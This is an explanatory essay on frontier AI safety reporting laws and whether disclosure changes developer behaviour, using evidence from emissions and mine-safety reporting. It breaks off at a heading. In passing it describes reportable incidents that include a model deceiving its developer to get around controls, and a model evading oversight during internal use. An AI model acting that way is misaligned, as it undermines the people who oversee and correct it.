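# Do AI developers' safety reports change how the developers behave and what overseers can see?

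## What do AI developers report, and to whom?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models, write several kinds of document about the severe risks of those models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack autonomously. Before a release, they explain how they will test for such risks and what they will do if they find them. They publish the results with the release. Later, they may have to tell a public authority how risky their own use of the model is, or that something has gone wrong. Regulators, auditors, researchers, journalists and the public act as overseers of these companies. They depend on these documents because few of them can see what happens inside the companies.

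For years AI developers wrote safety reports by choice. California has required the reports since 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce comparable duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers hope that mandatory reporting will make developers more careful and let outsiders see more of what they do, but evidence of one effect is not evidence of the other.

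### From model cards to legal duties

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should also publish a short "model card" describing the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Developers adopted the format, and the cards grew longer as their models became more general. Many are now called system cards and also cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

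Developers next made promises to governments, with no penalties for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on what the models can do and where they fall short. The British government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit that November, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed practices that such policies might contain. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, a standing document on how they would handle severe risks, in time for the next summit in France.

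California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as a stricter version of SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. In the text of SB 53, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the legislators found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. SB 53 therefore largely makes the voluntary system mandatory and enforces it with fines.

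The EU reached a similar result in a different way. Its AI Act puts duties on the providers of the most advanced models, and the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how a provider can meet them.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment weakened the act by cutting its maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's first violation can cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment's text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 closely, even in its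 findings. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois was the third state to legislate and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

### One release and its documents

An imaginary developer earns more than $500 million a year, has signed the EU Code and plans to release a new model in California and the EU in December 2026. It trained the model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for SB 53 to apply. Its revenue makes it a "large frontier developer", so it has the heavier duties under that law.

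The developer's own staff write the **safety framework** before the model exists. Under SB 53, it must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) against theft, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must post the framework on its website, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU Code also requires the developer to define risk tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose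 models, within five business days of confirming it. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates such a document, with sections on monitoring after release, independent assessors and responsibilities within the company.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it publishes no framework or breaks the one it has published. The law is unusual in that developers write their own commitments, which Kodama and Chen (2026) describe as legally binding in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff. The state does not decide how demanding these commitments must be, so a developer that promises less has less to violate. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, and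 developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

**The system card** comes out on release day. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as the model, and accepts a system card in its place. Smaller frontier developers need only give a web address, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

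The system card is public, but the developer may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security if it describes what kind of thing it removed and why, and keeps the unredacted version for five years. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework. A statement made in good faith and reasonable at the time is exempt, so a prosecutor would have to show more than that a test result later turned out to be wrong.

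**The risk report** covers more than the card. It presents a developer's evidence on how much risk its models and practices currently pose, sometimes for several models together. None of the three state laws requires a document of that name. The nearest legal equivalent is the Model Report that signatories of the Code must submit to the AI Office, which must contain far more than SB 53 requires developers to publish. The developer has to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports by the external evaluators it engaged, and an outline of how it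 plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The developer must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can extend the deadline by up to 15 business days if the developer has sent an interim report and, in the Office's view, is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the developer then sends an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The developer publishes a summarised version only "as necessary".

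**The confidential filing** covers the risks of a developer's internal use of its own models. Developers sometimes use a model before anyone else does, and a model that evades oversight can do damage without ever reaching a customer. So SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. (In New York, a different schedule needs the regulator's agreement.) The Office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal for these summaries. The legislature exempted the summaries from public-records requests, and within the Office only staff with a specific need may read them. A large developer that fails to file faces the same penalty of up to $1 million.

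In California, a developer must file an **incident report** after a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days from discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. Members of the public can also file reports. From 1 January 2027 the Office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the reports once a year. Until then, outsiders have no official way to see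 what has been filed.

The EU Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The developer follows up at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. For example, if someone steals the weights of our developer's model and no one is known to be hurt, the developer should report it to the AI Office within five days, because the Code lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 doesn't require a report for the theft alone.

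### What the four regimes require

The table lists the main duties of large developers as of December 2026. The Illinois column follows the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature, so details of the signed act may differ. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the act's penalties and the start dates of the act and the audit duty.

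| | California SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Public | Full text to AI Office; summary to public as necessary | Public, "in detail" | Public |
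| At release | Public transparency report | Model Report to AI Office | Public transparency report | Public transparency report, partly machine-readable |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary about every 3 months | No separate filing | Confidential summary about every 3 months | Confidential summary about every 3 months |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
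| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Set by the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Text | AGORA | European Union | New York State Assembly | Illinois General Assembly |

Only the requirements in the first two columns are binding in December 2026. The New York State Senate's codified text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) still includes a note that the act takes effect in 2027.

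Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but developers must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and note that Meta, which declined, must show by other means that it complies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signatories gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act. This probably overstates the benefit, because the drafters wrote in the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows it to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or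 €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's authorities have much weaker tools. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The statute clearly leaves design and disclosure to companies. For verification, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and the Attorney General can sue, but the law gives neither the power to inspect a model or demand test data. Verification depends heavily on employees, whom the law protects if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do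 so.

New York and Illinois also require a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement that names its main owners and contact persons, and it can be penalized $1,000 for each day without one. Illinois also requires an audit. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and the state authorities also receive the redacted version. No such audit will take place before 2028, so evidence on whether audits make reports more accurate must for now come from other industries.

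### Carefulness and legibility

All these duties concern carefulness and legibility, which are easy to confuse. *Carefulness* is what an organisation does to find and reduce risk, such as running tests, building safeguards and delaying releases. *Legibility* is how well an outsider can tell from the available record what the organisation does, what it promised and whether it kept the promise.

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The EU Code has separate provisions for disclosure and conduct. Measure 4.2, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, governs conduct. It allows a signatory to go ahead with a model only if the signatory has determined that the risks are acceptable, and otherwise requires it to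 restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary. Commitment 7, which contains the Model Report, covers disclosure to the AI Office. SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure rules, with one large exception, a developer's duty to comply with its own framework.

Suppose our imaginary developer has for years tested every model for help with biological weapons before release, without telling anyone. When SB 53 comes into force, the developer publishes a summary of the tests, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Researchers can now compare the results with the thresholds in its framework and ask why it released a model that came close to one. The developer has become more legible, but it is no more careful than before, because it has not run any extra tests or delayed any releases. If it had instead doubled its testing and kept the results private, it would have become more careful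 without outsiders being able to see it.

A longer system card can be evidence that a developer is more legible, but not that it is more careful. Evidence of carefulness has to come from the developer's conduct, such as running a test it would otherwise have skipped or holding back a release. Reports also make a developer more legible only to the people who can read them. A quarterly summary that only a few officials in Sacramento may read doesn't make the developer more legible to anyone else.

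## Why would having to report change what an organisation does?

A company can meet a duty to report by changing only what it writes. The duty makes the company more careful only if reporting also affects its decisions about tests, safeguards and releases. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that if outside experts could verify what developers report about safety, less cautious developers would face more scrutiny, spend more on safety and adopt the best practices of others. The group, which included Google DeepMind staff, was proposing a reporting system and did not measure the effects of one.

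Having to report may change what a company does in several ways, each of which can work or fail separately. The company may learn something while preparing the report. Its staff may make decisions more carefully because they expect to have to explain them. Customers, voters, journalists or courts may punish the company for what they read, and false statements may expose it to fines. Its managers may also not want to look worse than their rivals.

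### The company has to measure what it reports

A developer that must report how much its model could help someone build a biological weapon has to test for this first. If it had never run such a test, it learns something nobody knew before. An engineer who sees a bad result may then fix the problem before anyone outside the company reads the report, so the duty to report can change what the developer does without any outside reaction.

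The duty has to make the developer measure something it would not otherwise have measured, though. California's SB 53 sets no standard for risk assessments, so a developer that has tested little can comply by summarising the few tests it has run. The result must also reach someone who can delay the release. If a compliance team collects the figures after the engineers have finished and sends them straight to the regulator, the people who built the model may never see them.

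Measuring performance can also lead people to improve the number rather than the thing it is meant to measure. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter by the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers on managing intelligence analysts, gives the example of the food company H. J. Heinz. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services before receiving them. This harmed the firm as a whole. Similarly, a developer that had to report how many safety tests it ran could raise the number by running easy tests.

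### Staff expect to justify themselves

People may behave differently just because they know that someone could read and question their report, even if nobody visibly does. This pressure is *implicit scrutiny*. Psychologists have studied something similar for decades by telling some people that they will have to explain a judgement and comparing them with people who expect no questions.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some participants confidentiality. The others expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with another participant, who was described to them as a liberal, as a conservative or not at all. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before taking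 a position, and others afterwards. The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale up to 7. Someone who saw only one side of the death penalty scored 1, while someone who weighed the viewpoints of victims and criminals against each other scored 5.

The results supported the three predictions that the researchers had made:

- People who knew the listener's views, and had not yet committed themselves, moved towards those views.
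- People who did not know the listener's views, and had not yet committed themselves, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections.
- People who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it.

The researchers measured these effects before any conversation took place, so expecting to have to explain was enough to produce them. Tetlock and colleagues think people avoid mental effort where they can. When people know what their audience thinks, the easiest way to satisfy it is to agree. When they don't know, they have to look for the weak points in their own reasoning. After people commit themselves publicly, changing their minds looks like weakness or an admission of error, so they look for reasons why they were right. In an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their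 jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

A decade later, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. They concluded that it leads people to think self-critically only under narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how they reached the decision and has a legitimate reason to ask. If the audience seems illegitimate, people may assert their views more strongly or stop trying. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

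AI developers' reports meet these conditions only in part. Staff who write a safety framework can still change their minds about what would count as too dangerous. By the time the system card comes out, managers have chosen the release date and salespeople may have promised the product to customers. People who only then start thinking about the reader are explaining a decision the company has already made, and the experiments suggest they will mostly defend it. A standing legal duty to report should help, because staff know during testing that a card will follow.

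A large developer can also predict fairly well what the EU's AI Office or a safety researcher hopes to read. Conforming to those hopes can be useful, as when a developer runs an extra test to please a regulator. But the change may be temporary. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's position and return to their own once the audience has gone.

An employee who drafts a system card answers first to a manager whose views they know well, rather than to the regulator. In Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress whatever information was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

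Experiments suggest that a weak warning of scrutiny does little to change how people judge evidence. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* describes experiments in which participants received 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half suggesting mismanagement and half suggesting innocence. In two groups, one of 86 students and one of 77 regulators, some participants were told that someone would assess their judgements. This had no measurable effect, and many had apparently missed or ignored the notice. In a third group, of 85 judges and legal professionals, some were told that they would have to justify themselves face to face to peers and professors. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes than colleagues who expected no such meeting, but they were no better at weighing the evidence for and against.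 The groups were small and contained different kinds of people, so the contrast between a weak and a strong warning is suggestive at best.

This matters for corporate reports because a company signs them, and individual engineers may not expect to answer for particular tests. Implicit scrutiny should work better where named people have to explain their own decisions to someone who can follow the details.

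*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) reviews 266 experiments from the broader literature. It finds that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, but warns that the findings do not always carry over to public administration. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories, and 73% used mostly students, in whom the effects are consistently larger than in professionals. The experiments are therefore good evidence that accountability can change how an individual thinks, but much weaker evidence that publishing a report changes how a company with thousands of employees behaves.

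Overseers also face the difficulty that catastrophes are rare, so they can seldom hold a developer accountable for the results of its safety work and must ask whether it followed a sound process. Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for judging process, which is that blaming people for outcomes they could not control is unfair and demoralising. They also report critics' worry that process rules turn into rituals and staff spend their effort on looking rigorous.

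### Outsiders respond to what they read

Reports can also change what a company does by informing people who can put pressure on it. Customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares, voters can press for stricter laws, journalists can embarrass the company, and injured people can sue it.

For outside pressure to change what a company does, its report must contain the relevant fact in a form that outsiders can find and understand. Someone with some power over the company must read the report and object to it. Managers must expect this reaction and decide that the easiest way to avoid it is to change what the company does. Leuz found that after several American states made drillers disclose their fracking chemicals, water pollution fell most in places with more local environmental groups and newspapers.

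Reporting puts less pressure on frontier AI companies because the people at risk often have little power over them. A business that buys access to a model wants it to be cheap and reliable. It has less reason to care about a small chance that a stranger will use the same model to attack a power grid, because most of the harm would fall on others. Investors may care if they expect lawsuits or a ban. Voters bear more of the risk, but they can respond only slowly, through legislators.

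Managers can also answer criticism with better public relations, without changing the tests or safeguards. They are more likely to change what the organisation does when critics ask for something specific, such as a missing test result, and can tell whether they got it.

### False statements carry liability

A developer might say in a report that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. If it can be fined when that statement is false, it may take more care to test every model. But it could also avoid the fine by removing the statement, which gives overseers less information about what it does without making the developer more careful.

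Liability therefore changes behaviour most when the law also specifies what the company must write about. SB 53 partly does this by listing required topics. Once a developer has made a precise promise, managers who want to skip a test have to consider that doing so might violate it, and the safety team can cite the promise against them. A promise to take "appropriate measures" gives the safety team much less to cite.

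Someone must also be able to prove the statement was false. The company usually holds the evidence, so a prosecutor may depend on an employee who comes forward. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith is sensible, because staff who feared a fine for every honest mistake would write as little as possible. But it gives a company no reason to look harder for problems, since a company that never ran a test can honestly say it knows of none.

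Finally, the penalty has to be large enough to notice. For a large developer, one maximum fine under SB 53 is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the fine changes behaviour, it will probably be because a public finding of dishonesty also loses the company customers, staff or political goodwill.

### Developers compare themselves with their peers

When several developers publish the results of similar tests, each can see where it lags. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a developer might revise its safety framework after learning from others about new risks. They propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. They also argue that a duty to report test results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. This might work partly because a developer worried about losing a race has less excuse to cut its testing if it can see that its rivals have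 not cut theirs.

This only works if the reports are comparable. If one developer tests its model with safeguards on and another with safeguards off, readers can learn little from the results about which is more careful, and each developer can choose the comparison that flatters it. Managers must also want to match the most careful developers, because a developer that finds it spends twice as much on testing as its rivals may decide to spend less.

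### An illustration: when does care pay?

A simple calculation shows how the reactions of outsiders and the threat of fines combine. The numbers are invented.

A developer can take care over a risk at a cost of *c*, or skip it and leave a fault. If it skips it, a reader examines the report with probability *q*. A reader who examines it finds the fault with probability *d*, and exposure then costs the developer *L* in fines, lost business and bad publicity. The developer's expected loss from skipping care is *q* × *d* × *L*, so care pays when

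*qdL* > *c*.

Let *c* = 2 and *L* = 50, in millions of dollars, and let *d* = 0.4. Care is then worth its cost if the developer believes that *q*, the chance of a serious reader, is greater than 2 ÷ (0.4 × 50), or 0.10. Suppose instead that the developer writes so vaguely that a reader finds the fault only one time in twenty, so that *d* = 0.05. The threshold rises to 2 ÷ (0.05 × 50), or 0.80. If *d* falls below 0.04, care isn't worth its cost even when the developer is certain that someone will read the report.

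The developer chooses both how careful to be and how clearly to write. If *q* is 0.5, its expected costs in millions of dollars are:

| | Clear report | Vague report |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 2 | 2 |
| Skips care | 10 | 1.25 |

A developer that must write clearly will take care, because 2 is less than 10. If it can write as it likes, its best option is to be careless and write vaguely. In this example, a rule about the report's content encourages care more than a larger audience would, because even at *q* = 0.75 the developer's loss from being careless and vague is less than 2.

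The model leaves out a good deal. Many people who work on AI safety would take care even if nobody read their reports, and for them the duty to report matters mainly as an argument to use on reluctant managers. The relevant *q* is the chance that decision-makers think someone will read the report, which may be well above or below the real chance. The model treats the company as one person, but the manager who saves the 2 may have left before the company loses the 50. It also assumes that care removes the fault, but a careful company may find a fault that it can't fix and have to disclose it, which gives it a reason not to look. And *L* covers only the developer's own losses from exposure, so taking care may not be worthwhile for the company even when the benefit to society would easily justify it.

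### Why companies do not disclose everything voluntarily

The calculation also assumes that vagueness carries no penalty. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed a classic economic argument which implies that the penalty should be large, because sensible readers will treat silence as bad news.

Suppose that every developer's safety practices deserve a score from 0 to 100, that the scores are spread evenly across that range, and that each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer is average and give it 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, readers know that the silent ones are in the bottom half and give them 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish.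 Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked in practice, no law would need to require disclosure.

Unravelling stops early if publishing harms the developer, for example because rivals learn from the report. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points. Developers that score below 20 then stay silent, because readers assume that a silent developer has the group's average score of 10, and even a developer with a score of 20 would be left with only 10 after publishing. Unravelling also stalls if readers don't notice what is missing, or if they think that a silent developer may have no information. A missing result may mean only that the developer hasn't run the test.

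The argument fails altogether when readers can't verify the claims and lying carries no penalty. A developer that deserves a score of 20 can then claim 80 as easily as one that deserves 80. Readers who understand this ignore both claims, so the better developer gains nothing by publishing.

Many claims in system cards are hard to verify. An outsider can check whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, but it is much harder to check what the model could do before the developer added safeguards, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, or whether a poor result ever delayed a launch. Penalties for false statements help because they make it riskier for a developer to report a much better result than it got. A mandate also removes the option of saying nothing about the topics it lists. But where the mandate permits redactions, a reader can't safely assume that a redacted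 passage contains bad news.

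## Has public reporting made organisations in other industries more careful?

Public reporting has made organisations more careful in several industries. After American and British lawmakers made companies publish figures on injuries, pollution or broken rules, they usually improved more than similar companies that the rules did not cover. In most of the better studies, the improvement was between about 8% and 14%. But public reporting has also failed. A famous finding about restaurant hygiene grades was not supported when other researchers re-examined it, and published death rates led some heart surgeons to avoid the sickest patients.

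These studies are evidence about carefulness because the researchers looked at what happened in mines, rivers and hospitals, as well as how good the reports were. The researchers' main difficulty was working out what the companies would have done without the reporting rule. For example, injuries in a mine may fall after its owner starts publishing injury figures simply because the owner has bought better machines.

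### How researchers isolate the effect of a reporting rule

Since October 2013, a British rule has required companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange to state their yearly greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rule does not require them to cut emissions. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) asked whether they did so anyway.

The researchers used emissions data from the EU's emissions trading system instead of relying on the annual reports. Large factories in Europe already had to report their emissions to this system, and accredited outsiders verify the figures. The data covered 2009 to 2018, and factories had produced them in the same way before and after the rule. The researchers matched 729 sites to their owners, 24 British companies and about 100 listed companies from other EU countries.

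The study used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group that is subject to a rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Comparing the two groups only after 2013 would have been misleading. The average British company in the study emitted about 0.8 million tonnes a year and the average company in the other group about 1.3 million, so the British companies would have looked cleaner with or without the rule. Comparing only the British companies before and after the rule would not have isolated its effect, because fuel prices and technology changed over the same years.

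The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

| | Emissions before | Emissions after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British companies | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Other EU companies | 150 | 147 | −2% |
| Difference between the changes | | | −8 percentage points |

The fall would probably have been 2% in Britain without the rule, as it was at the other companies, so the remaining 8 points are the rule's estimated effect.

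With hundreds of sites and ten years of data, the researchers did this with a regression. In simplified form, for emissions *E* at a given site in a given year, it is

ln(*E*) = site effect + year effect + *b* × (British owner and rule in force) + other factors.

The site effect removes lasting differences between factories, so each factory is compared with itself. The year effect removes anything that affected every company at once, such as a recession. The remaining effect, *b*, was −0.082. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means emissions were 1 − *e*^(−0.082), or about 8%, lower than they would otherwise have been. Emissions also fell by 10% to 13% relative to sales and production costs, so the companies had not just produced less. Their profit margins did not change significantly.

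All of this assumes that without the rule both groups would have followed *parallel trends*. Nobody can test that directly, but the groups did move together in the three years before the rule. Researchers also have to look for other events that affected only one group. In 2013 Britain introduced an extra carbon charge for electricity producers. Downar and colleagues left power suppliers out of the analysis because they might otherwise have attributed the charge's effect to the reporting rule.

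The study's main weakness is that the effect seems to have been temporary. The British companies' emissions fell as soon as the rule came in and stayed lower for about two years, then the gap between the groups closed. The 8% is an average over the whole period. The study also covers only 24 British companies. It counts only direct emissions from European sites, so a company that shut down its own generator and bought electricity instead would have looked cleaner than it was.

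### Companies respond to their rivals' figures

More than two-thirds of the British companies in that study had already voluntarily reported emissions data to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects companies' climate information for investors. If a reporting rule worked only by revealing what companies had kept private, these companies would have had little reason to change.

Even British companies that had already disclosed their emissions voluntarily changed after reporting became mandatory. Grewal, in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, compared them with voluntary disclosers in other countries. After the rule, the British companies cut their emissions by 11.8% relative to the others. The results were similar when Grewal compared them with private British companies, which the rule did not cover.

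Grewal's explanation is that the early disclosers learned how their emissions compared with their rivals'. A company that ranks third among the ten in its industry that publish may discover that it is only average when another twenty have to publish as well. Grewal found that the more a company's ranking worsened once everyone reported, the more it went on to cut its emissions, especially if it saw them as a risk to its reputation. On average, the early disclosers didn't relax their efforts, although a company that found itself far ahead of its rivals could have. Early disclosers in high-emitting industries also cut more, which suggests that some of them expected a carbon tax or another costly rule to follow.

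These companies calculated their own emissions, so part of the reported fall could reflect a change in how they counted. Grewal checked whether the figures from before and after the rule were comparable, but Downar and colleagues' verified data are stronger evidence that emissions fell.

An American programme provides a separate test of whether companies learn from their rivals. Since 2010 thousands of power plants, refineries and factories have had to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which first published the figures in January 2012. In its first year the programme covered more than 6,200 facilities, which produced roughly half of all US emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared these facilities with Canadian ones, whose emissions had been public since 2004. There was no significant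 change while only the agency could see the American figures, but after publication the American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Their owners also invested more, and Tomar found no sign that the fall came from cutting production or moving it abroad.

Several of Tomar's results suggest that managers were studying each other's reports. Differences in emissions within industries shrank by 20% to 31%. Facilities that emitted more than their peers for the same activity later made larger cuts. This pattern appeared when Tomar ranked facilities using figures that were already public at the time, but not when he used newer figures that managers could not yet have seen. That is hard to explain unless managers were responding to what they read. The reports often gave emissions for individual boilers and furnaces, which is enough detail to be useful to an engineer.

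The effect was larger for facilities whose senators supported action on climate change, and Tomar suggests that their owners were worried about future legislation. He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The main weakness is that facilities certify their own reports, with no outside verification. The agency ran electronic checks and could impose fines of up to $37,500 a day, but at the time of the study it had never taken enforcement action under the programme.

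The two estimates of about 8% do not necessarily confirm each other, because the British rule mostly gathered scattered public data in one place, while the American programme revealed figures that most facilities had never disclosed. In *Does Climate Disclosure Work to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, a law review article on this research, Williams (2025) sees grounds for "cautious optimism", which seems about right for a modest effect that may not last.

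### Known facts can matter more in a prominent place

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. The section required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, they also had to announce it within four business days.

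Anyone could already look up these records on the website of the federal mine safety agency, but few people did. Mines often belonged to subsidiaries, so finding out which large company was responsible for a mine took some work. The new rule put the records for all of a company's mines in one document that investors read and top managers had to certify.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with about 23,500 whose owners did not. In the first group, citations for breaking safety rules fell by 11% per hour of inspection relative to the other mines. Injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work fell by 13%, which is roughly one fewer injury a year for every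 500 full-time miners. The abstract of the final version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), reports the same pattern.

Safety also cost the companies money. In coal mines, output per hour of work fell by 7.1% relative to the other mines, which raised labour costs by an estimated 0.9% of revenue. This makes it more plausible that the mines had changed how they worked, because a company that only improves its paperwork has no reason to dig less coal per hour.

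Investors may have supplied some of the pressure. Before the rule, share prices did not clearly react when the agency posted an imminent danger order on its website. Once companies also had to announce such orders themselves, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% over five days. Mutual funds cut their holdings in quarters with such announcements, and funds that advertised socially responsible investing cut them most. The evidence on share prices is fairly weak statistically, though, and managers may have cared as much about embarrassment as about the share price.

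Minor citations fell along with serious ones, which suggests that lenient inspectors weren't behind the fall. If inspectors had been recording serious violations as minor ones because serious citations would now appear in financial reports, minor citations should have risen or at least held steady. Leniency also wouldn't easily explain the fall in injuries.

The larger worry is that public anger over the disaster that led to the law, rather than the reporting requirement, may have pushed well-known listed companies to improve safety more than private ones. Christensen and colleagues tested this with an earlier case. After a disaster at the Sago mine in 2006, Congress passed a safety law that applied to all mines, and listed and private owners responded alike. This makes public anger a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because two disasters can provoke different reactions.

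### Local people put pressure on drillers and water suppliers

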